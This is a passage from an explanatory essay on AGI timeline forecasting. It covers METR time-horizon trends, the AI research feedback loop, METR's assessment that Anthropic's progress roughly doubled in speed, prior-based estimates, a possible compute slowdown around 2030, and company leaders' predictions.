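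As effective compute grows, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. Multiplying effective compute by a certain factor raises f from 50% to 73%, and each further multiplication by that factor raises it to 88%, then 95%, 98% and 99.3%. Kwa's range for this factor is about 4.5 to 67.

Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software is becoming 5 times as efficient each year and computing power is growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute is growing 13-fold. If those rates held, each step would take roughly 1.1 years with a multiple of 17, which is in the middle of the range. Getting from 37.5% to 99% takes 5.1 steps, or 5.7 years, so the date would be autumn 2031. With a multiple of 4.5 it would be early 2029, and with 67 it would be spring 2034. The actual model gives a median of 2032. It lets growth rates change as AI takes over more of the research, as better algorithms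 become harder to find and as the supply of computing power grows more slowly.

Kwa made the model conservative on purpose. It assumes that time horizons don't accelerate, that AI never automates everything, and that AI's speed at one task can't make up for slow human work on another. It still predicts 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Kwa therefore thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

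Kwa's model is a useful check on the larger one because it reaches a fairly early date without the most disputed assumption. But Kwa calls the inputs educated guesses, spent about 15 hours on the project, and puts little weight on the exact year. The model also can't be tested well against the past, because AI automated very little of the research before 2025.

### Tasks that software can't mark

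All these forecasts have to extrapolate from the tasks researchers can measure to the rest of the work. METR's original paper found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and in a later study AI's performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. Reinforcement learning may be widening the gap between measurable tasks and other work, because it works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that other fields may not have sped up as much.

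*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also tried tasks that require judgement for its November 2026 update. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An AI would need abilities like these to choose research directions, and a 27-hour horizon on programming tasks did not guarantee them.

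Models are improving at this work too. METR rated the best designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But two ratings on a rough scale aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Companies have begun to publish results from their own research, which is closer to the work the forecasts are about. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how its staff use AI agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI's overall success rate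 suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours on real research, a ninth of METR's 27 hours. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the horizon on real research is about 11 months behind METR's.

The gap is larger at higher success rates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated 80% horizons on METR's scale from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months. Some of this gap may come from the comparison itself, because Naam's figures for METR's scale are extrapolations and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model could not do better than 80%.

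Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026. That is a short record, and staff may give harder tasks to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. But if the two horizons do grow at different rates, a fixed delay can't be added to the date from METR's tasks. If the horizon on real research starts at three hours and doubles every seven months, it will not reach a work-year until spring 2032, more than three years after that date.

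## How does the date move when AI speeds up AI research?

Most of the calculations so far extend a trend measured when people did nearly all the work of improving AI. If AI takes over more of that work, the trend should steepen and the date should move earlier. How far it moves depends on whether each improvement speeds up the next, or research runs short of something that more AI can't supply.

The table shows the arithmetic for milestones at three distances. The middle columns assume that the pace of progress increases once. The last column assumes that the pace has already doubled and doubles again every year.

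| Wait at the old pace | Pace steady at 1.4× | Pace steady at 2× | Pace 2× now, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 17 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 4 years | 34 months | 24 months | 15 months |
| 8 years | 69 months | 48 months | 23 months |

Suppose one forecaster thinks a milestone is two years away at the old pace of research, and another thinks it is eight. Their dates differ by six years if the pace stays the same, but by only 14 months if it keeps doubling. A forecaster who expects strong acceleration therefore doesn't need to know very precisely how much work remains to predict the date.

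### The feedback loop

The process is a loop, which Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides into three stages:

1. Better AI supplies more research labour.
2. More labour adds to the total research effort, which also includes computing power for experiments.
3. More research effort makes AI better.

Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more effort than the last. When AI helps to improve AI, progress accelerates only if better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Otherwise each improvement takes longer than the one before, though progress may still be faster than with human researchers alone.

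To combine labour with computing power, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI can do four times as much research labour each time better software doubles effective compute. If computing power stays fixed, quadrupling the labour multiplies research effort by 4^0.55, or about 2.1. The next doubling then takes less time than the last if it needs less than 2.1 times as much effort.

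| Effort each doubling needs, compared with the last | Time each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for five doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 30% less | 17 months |
| 2 times | 7% less | 26 months |
| 3 times | 40% more | 66 months |

The top two rows behave like the 1960 population curve and reach infinity on a fixed date, after 20 months in one case and seven and a half years in the other. Real progress could not reach infinity, partly because developers have to train a new model before they benefit from a new algorithm. When Lifland and colleagues added this training time to their forecasting model in August 2026, the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs fell.

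A shortage of computing power reduces how much research effort extra labour produces. If the exponent on labour were 0.3 instead of 0.55, four times the labour would produce only 1.5 times the effort. In the middle row of the table, each doubling would then take about 30% longer than the last, instead of less time. Some economists go further and think extra labour achieves very little unless computing power for experiments also grows faster.

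AI could ease the chip shortage by choosing better experiments. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats this ability, called research taste, separately from coding. Automated coding lets researchers set up experiments faster, but this helps less and less once experiments are waiting for chips. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. In August, Eli Lifland of the project estimated that the best human researchers' taste is worth about four times as much as the median researcher's.

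In the model's fastest simulations, improvements in taste are enough to make each doubling quicker than the last, and superintelligence follows within months of AI taking over the research. In others, the acceleration slows, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more chips are available. In December 2025, Lifland gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within a year of full coding automation and a 60% chance of arriving within three years.

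### How one group's dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has published several forecasts since April 2025, and its assumptions about this loop explain two of the biggest changes.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (the scenario *AI 2027*) | Full coding automation, then superintelligence | Both during 2027 |
| December 2025 | Full coding automation | 3–5 years later than in the previous model |
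| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, according to all the authors |

*AI 2027* describes month by month how AI might take over its own development, on a faster schedule than some of its team expected. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the co-authors, says that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 while the team was writing, and that other members had medians as late as the early 2030s.

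The December delay came more from changes to the model than from new evidence. The earlier model had assumed that AI would speed up research a lot before it could do all the coding. The authors decided they had overestimated this early speedup, and reducing it made full coding automation arrive later. With median inputs, the old model had given 2027 or 2028 for a slightly more demanding coding milestone, and the new one gave 2032. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the later date, though he still felt that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away. Lifland set his own forecast about a year and a half later than the model's, to allow for errors in it and possible shortages of training data.

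In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their dates forward because AI had got better at coding faster than they expected. Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. According to the AI Futures Project, they had new results from METR, including some for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Both had assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo's date also moved because he had lowered the time horizon he required.

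The August change was smaller. The new methods, based on uplift and revenue, roughly agreed with the method based on time horizons. Kokotajlo set his forecast one month earlier than the model's because events seemed to be following *AI 2027* at about three-quarters of its speed, and that pace pointed to an Automated Coder in mid-2027.

The November forecast is for a later milestone, so the change is larger than the table suggests. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason was evidence that AI was already speeding up research far more than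 they had assumed since December.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and required the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR employees. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

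METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic had made progress that would have taken about two years at the old rate.

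The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offered for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is probably too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.4 is probably too low.

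Results from unreleased models make the acceleration easier to see. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic's scores had jumped once, with the model Mythos, and had otherwise risen at the same rate as before. The results from unreleased models don't fit that explanation. Outsiders who see only released models will therefore notice an acceleration late.

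A speed-up matters less for the feedback loop if something other than AI caused it. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

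Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Others can examine the method behind the estimate of 1.9, but not METR's reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI, which were redacted.

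Anthropic seems to think that AI is speeding up its work a lot. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the prospectus for its share sale, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold for doubled progress.

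### From a speed-up to a date

Lifland and colleagues first separated AI's contribution from the rest, and estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This is close to the result of a simple calculation in which AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The speed-up came about five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. The August version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive of any author's.

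They then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
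| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7× speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method assumes that AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, without further acceleration, and still gives a date of 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. That forecast therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. It would be wrong if the recent rate were a temporary burst, or if AI needed more improvement than the method assumes to match the best researchers.

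For the last method, the authors took the thousands of possible futures in the full model and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November. In these futures, AI had usually reached the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and it went on automating its own development. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates became later, because this selected futures in which the speed-up had grown more slowly than in most of the first group.

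Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model has the right structure. But the authors had to discard nearly all of the model's futures, which suggests that something in it was wrong. If the error was in the structure, the surviving futures may match November's figure for the wrong reasons, and their dates may be no more reliable than those of the discarded ones. The authors looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. They also published quickly because they considered the subject urgent and warned that the calculations might contain mistakes.

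The date also depends on the choice of 1.7. If the figure for all developers' models, 1.4, is right instead, 80% of the acceleration gives a speed-up of only about 1.3 (1.4^0.8). According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so AI would be speeding up research about as much as he had thought. The date should still be somewhat earlier than in August, because most of METR's other estimates are higher than 1.4. But February 2027 is hard to justify without treating 1.7 as nearly certain.

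Some people had expected dates like these before METR's assessment. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. He wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that he held this view reluctantly and had based it on public information.

### How much work is AI doing?

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) works out the size of the effect step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

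Researchers mainly affect the software side of effective compute, not the size of training runs, so software progress has to speed up by more than the total growth rate does. If software normally provides half of the growth, it has to improve three times as fast to double the total rate, and if it normally provides two-thirds, two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for doubt about METR's figures.

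Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making software improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. After several months at this pace, researchers have used up more of the easy ideas, so they need still more labour to maintain it. Cotra roughly estimates the current uplift at ten times.

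Anthropic's employees informally report an uplift of about 12. The figures agree, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them, as the gap between earlier surveys and controlled trials suggests. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that gives a more objective comparison. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer model Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This is consistent with a rapid rise in research labour. But the experiment covers only one task, and because it compares two AI models, it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

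Tadepalli thinks Cotra's side of the argument gives AI too much credit. METR ruled out training computation as the main cause, but a company also uses computing power for experiments, and has a strong incentive to buy more when AI makes its researchers more productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, tripling the pace of software progress takes an uplift of about 7.4 through labour alone, but only 3 if computing power for experiments also triples. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is less than 50%, instead of 80%.

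The forecast would change a lot depending on whether the past year's acceleration came mostly from AI doing more of the research or from extra computing power for experiments. An AI that can do more research can immediately help build a better one, but more computing power has to come from new chips or from other uses of the company's existing ones. The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest developers' use of them. If extra experiments caused much of the acceleration, the pace could stay high for a while without continuing to double. How much they contributed depends on how fast Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew.

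### From automated research to superintelligence

Cotra finds that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, because researchers who can do a year's work in a month would soon build AI that makes them faster still. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, and it requires more than a continuation of the past year's trend. If the pace is now twice the old one and doubles over the next year, that year will produce about 2.9 years of progress at the old rate. For superintelligence to arrive in that year, it would have to require no more progress than that, or the pace would have to grow faster.

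Davidson separates two questions that this extrapolation combines: how soon AI will be able to do all AI research, and whether progress will keep accelerating once it does. On the first, he thinks METR's evidence clearly favours earlier dates, because AI is better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He has changed his view on the second only moderately, because the evidence is stronger for some parts of the feedback loop than for others.

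Davidson now thinks the link between better AI and more research labour is much stronger than he previously thought, because a moderate rise in the capability index brought a large rise in labour. He has only slightly raised his estimate of how much progress a given amount of research effort produces, because some of the faster progress came from techniques such as reinforcement learning and not from extra effort. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should raise this estimate more, since they need another explanation for the faster progress.

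Davidson argues that labour has already roughly doubled the pace of AI progress without a matching acceleration in computing power, which rules out the strongest version of the claim that computing power is a bottleneck. He still thinks a shortage of it could slow progress later, when AI supplies much more labour for each chip. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers could not discover or use them without larger training runs. Tadepalli's objection weakens Davidson's argument as well as Cotra's, because if Anthropic greatly increased its computing power for experiments, the past year is a poor test of what labour can do without such an increase.

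Davidson therefore thinks an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable, and is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project seems to be. But he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if the feedback loop then fades, so six years of progress at the old pace would take two to three years.

Another objection is that even if AI soon automates AI research, superintelligence would not quickly follow. In the AI Futures Project's model, going from a Superhuman AI Researcher to an AI that matches top experts in virtually every field mostly takes more AI research. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that people who expect later dates usually dispute this step. They think AI will need data from other fields, which it can't get by doing more AI research. METR studied progress inside an AI company, so its findings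 don't help settle this dispute.

The objection applies much more to the project's 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 than to its date for the Superhuman AI Researcher. A very capable AI researcher might find ways to learn other professions from less data or from simulations. Otherwise, it would have to wait for results from the outside world, and ten times as much research labour would not make a year-long trial finish sooner.

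## Why are some forecasts decades wide and others a single year?

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher within about a year. Someone who knew only that people had been trying and failing to build AGI since 1956 would have to allow for it taking centuries. The difference comes mostly from forecasters' assumptions about how far away the goal is and whether progress will keep its present pace.

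### Starting from near-ignorance

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from its past successes and failures alone. Applied to AGI, it treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by assuming that every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success within the next m years is

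m / (n + m + 1)

By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failures. The chance of success reaches 10% within 8 years, 50% after 71 years, in 2097, and 90% after about 640 years. More failures lengthen all these waits in the same proportion, so the 90% wait is always 81 times the 10% wait.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, made this calculation with the 64 failures up to 2020 and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He then rejected it because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, and ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. The early figures also depend on how long a trial lasts. Two-year trials give 83% for the first decade, and one-month trials give 99%. Trial length matters less as failures accumulate (after 70 years, one-month trials still give a median wait of about 70 years),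 but the excessive optimism at the start still inflates the later estimates.

Davidson therefore chose a lower chance of success in the first year, based on how long comparable efforts had taken. For example, he listed 11 major scientific and technological advances, which had a median completion time of 75 years. He settled on 1 in 300, and thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable. If the first-year chance is 1/N, the formula becomes

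m / (n + m + N − 1)

Setting N to 300 lowers the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 from 20% to 4%. With the same N and the 70 failures up to 2026, the median wait for AGI is 369 years.

But a year in the 2020s includes far more research than a year in the 1950s. When Davidson counted percentage increases in total research time, instead of years, as trials, the chance by 2036 rose to 8%, and when he used the computing power of the largest AI systems, it rose to 15%. Both quantities were growing fast, so many trials would fit into the next 16 years. His final estimate, which combined the three versions and a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that he found plausible gave 1–18% by 2036 and 5–35% by 2100.

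One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, objected that research has no clear "first trial" that anyone could sensibly assign a probability. Davidson agrees that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, but argues that the inputs matter more than this assumption. He compared the constant-chance model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The multi-step model gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades the two agreed within a factor of two.

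More seriously, as Davidson also acknowledges, the method ignores all evidence of how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made the near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. After the progress of the past five years, it probably makes them too low. The method is still useful against the argument that seventy years of failure make AGI unlikely soon. In Davidson's framework, putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% requires starting from the view, before any research had been done, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

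### How the pace of progress sets the width

Evidence about the remaining gap and the rate of progress can narrow a forecast a great deal. If the wait is the gap divided by yearly progress, the same uncertainty about the gap produces a narrower range of dates when progress is faster. The table shows four possible gaps, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, and how long each takes to close. In the middle column, progress is 1 order of magnitude a year for four years and 0.3 a year after that.

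| Gap | Always 1 a year | 1 a year, then 0.3 after four years | Always 0.3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders | 2 years | 2 years | 6.7 years |
| 4 orders | 4 years | 4 years | 13.3 years |
| 6 orders | 6 years | 10.7 years | 20 years |
| 8 orders | 8 years | 17.3 years | 26.7 years |

A forecaster who is unsure whether the gap is 2 or 8 orders of magnitude has a six-year range if fast progress continues, and a range of more than 15 years if it slows.

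The slowdown also changes the shape of the forecast. Suppose every gap from 0 to 8 orders of magnitude is equally likely. The chance that AGI has arrived then rises by 12.5 percentage points a year for the first four years, and by 3.75 points a year afterwards. The median is four years away with or without the slowdown, but the date by which the chance reaches 90% moves from about 7 years away to nearly 15. Some forecasters say that AGI will come either soon or much later because they expect the next few years to close much more of the gap than the years after them.

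It also means that waiting for more evidence may not narrow the range. In a discussion of its forecasting model, the AI Futures Project said that it expects its uncertainty to shrink as new data come in, but that the uncertainty could grow if AI seems further away than expected. More of the probability would then fall in the years of slower growth, where it is spread over a longer period.

In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Benjamin Todd very roughly gives a 40% chance that AI will have transformative effects within the next few years, a 30% chance that it will do so later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a wait of decades. If "the next few years" means up to the end of 2029, that is about 12 percentage points a year until then and 5 a year from then until 2036. Todd adds that these figures can move by 25 points depending on the day.

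### Will progress slow around 2030?

The argument for a slowdown is that AI has grown by taking a larger share of existing resources, and that share can't keep growing forever. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, already uses around half of its most advanced capacity for them. After one more doubling, growth would depend on how fast TSMC could build new factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours estimates that ASML might support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by a little over 50% a year, compared with the three- to fivefold annual growth of recent years.

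Electricity is a limit too. At current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many would use 40% or more. Money is already getting tighter. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in that year's third quarter. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow or find investors to expand faster than their income.

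Longer projects also slow the growth of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, larger increases in computing power take longer to plan and build, and investors facing uncertain returns will want to see results from one stage before paying for the next. Developers have also been training each model for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Epoch AI finds that training runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027.

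The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that if AI has no transformative commercial success by about 2029, repeating this decade's growth in training computation will take until about 2050. Anyone who thinks AGI needs that much more computation should therefore have a two-decade gap in their forecast.

80,000 Hours expects that with less growth in computing power, two years of progress at the recent pace would take three to five years. If the supply of new researchers also ran short, it would take five to seven. With the table's drop from 1 to 0.3 a year, it would take 6.7 years, which is close to the pessimistic end of these estimates. If progress fell only to 0.5 a year, the largest gap in the table would close in 12 years instead of 17.3.

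More spending can ease most of these limits. Todd puts the revenue of the leading AI developers at about $100 billion a year and says it has more than tripled annually for over four years. If that continued, it would reach $10 trillion around 2030. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC invested only $150 billion in total over the past five years. Growth in chip sales has slowed since 2023, but Epoch AI finds no statistically significant evidence of further slowing since 2024. AI could also make up for a shortage of researchers by doing more of the research.

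Growth in computing power is therefore likely to slow around 2030 if AI is still mainly a tool by then, but a slowdown is much less certain if AI is earning trillions of dollars or doing most AI research. This supports forecasts that give AGI a high chance of arriving in the next few years, with a long tail of later dates. It doesn't support a confident prediction that AGI will come either before 2030 or not for decades, because an AI that was nearly good enough in 2030 could become AGI a few years later even at the slower pace.

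### Where a single year comes from

Some single years are modes, the years forecasters think most likely, that readers have mistaken for predictions. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published it, that their medians were somewhat later, and that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive. At publication, Astral Codex Ten had told readers to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast.

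The confusion grew when the AI Futures Project published new forecasts. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complains that the Washington Post compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median, and that several other newspapers compared the old mode with the output of a new model run on median inputs. The size of the apparent delay depends on which figures are compared. The table treats a year with no month as the middle of that year.

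| Kokotajlo's forecasts for AGI | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mode and new median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3½ years |
| Old median and new median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Old mode and new mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |

A median without its range is also misleading. *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) illustrates this with Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast of when AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was 2030, four years away, but Kokotajlo put a 10% chance on it happening within about a year and a 10% chance on it happening after 2050. By US presidential term, the probabilities were 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later ones. Ord notes that academics may hope people will read a named year as a median, but most treat it as "the moment they are allowed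 to start complaining". Most people who hear "four years" will also think it means three to five.

Other single years come from treating a guess as a fact. Kurzweil's 2045 depends on an exact threshold of computing power, and other dates on an exact growth rate. A gap of 6 orders of magnitude takes six years to close at exactly 1 order a year, but between 4.6 and 8.6 years if the rate could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3. The error grows with the length of the forecast, so an assumption that barely affects a two-year forecast can make a twenty-year one badly wrong. Assumptions about future growth can matter even more. Changing a single parameter could move the AI Futures Model's date from 2028 to 2049.

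### One forecaster's doubt and disagreement between forecasters

A wide range can mean that each forecaster is unsure, or that each is confident but they disagree. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and another gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between 2043 and 2047. Each range is four years wide. Someone who trusts both forecasters equally should have an 80% range of nearly 18 years, even though both think AGI is very unlikely to arrive near the middle of it.

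Groups of forecasters can also give similar dates even when their members are very uncertain. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, AI experts and superforecasters gave medians only three years apart, but the median expert's middle 50% range was 26 years wide. Judging only by the agreement between the two groups, a reader would think the date was much better known than it is.

In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, forecast when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. Kokotajlo's median has since moved later and Erdil's earlier. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is now 2045.

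Ord argues that such disagreement should make everyone's range wider. To hold a narrow range, you would have to think equally well-informed people who disagree with you are almost certainly wrong. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. One commenter on the essay gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. The commenter found that taking account of other people's views made the range only a bit wider and the median later.

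How much to widen the range depends on why people disagree. If they are forecasting different events, averaging their dates adds confusion, and clearer definitions would help more. But Sarma and colleagues find that definitions account for only part of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Ord's advice is sensible in that case, though it gives old forecasts as much weight as new ones unless someone updates them. METR's October evidence that AI progress had doubled in speed is a good reason to give less weight to earlier forecasts that people have not revised.

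Even a forecast that allows for almost any date can be overconfident about how events will unfold. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence reportedly spanned 168 years, from 2027 to 2195. Yet the speed-up in AI research that he and his colleagues estimated in November still surprised them.

### The dates that company leaders give

The heads of the largest AI companies give some of the earliest dates. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind uses AGI to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. He said in autumn 2024 that it could be as little as ten years away, and in January 2025 that it was "probably 3–5 years away". In June 2026 he called it "only a few years out". The last two statements both imply a date of roughly 2028 to 2030, so most of the change in his forecast came between autumn 2024 and January 2025.

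Dario Amodei of Anthropic avoids the term AGI. In January 2025 he said that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he described it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and said it would almost certainly come by 2030. In January 2026 he said that if the exponential trend continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. That condition matters because the strongest argument for a later date is that the trend will slow.

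Sam Altman of OpenAI has been less specific. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues listed him among the chief executives who had predicted AGI within five years. The standard in OpenAI's charter, "most economically valuable work", is easier to meet than Amodei's. By July 2026, Altman was saying "We are, like, in the singularity now", which can't be checked against any event.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has kept roughly the same date for longer than any of them. In a blog post at the end of 2011, his forecast for human-level AI was a lopsided distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. In 2023 he still gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. His target is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, so it does not have to match the best experts.

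All four have a financial interest in AGI seeming close, because it helps their companies attract investors and staff. They may also have been unusually optimistic before they founded their companies. But they see unreleased models and internal results that outsiders don't. Todd found that over the past 18 months company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. The same correction would turn a three-year prediction into three to nine years, but nobody has tested the rule over such a long period.

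Some predictions deserve more skepticism. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 in testable terms and gave it about a 6% chance. That estimate dates from late 2025, before METR measured the recent acceleration, but early 2027 is now only weeks away, so progress would have to accelerate even more for the forecast to come true. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to give these statements less weight, but it doesn't imply that the opposite is true.

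### From capability to social change

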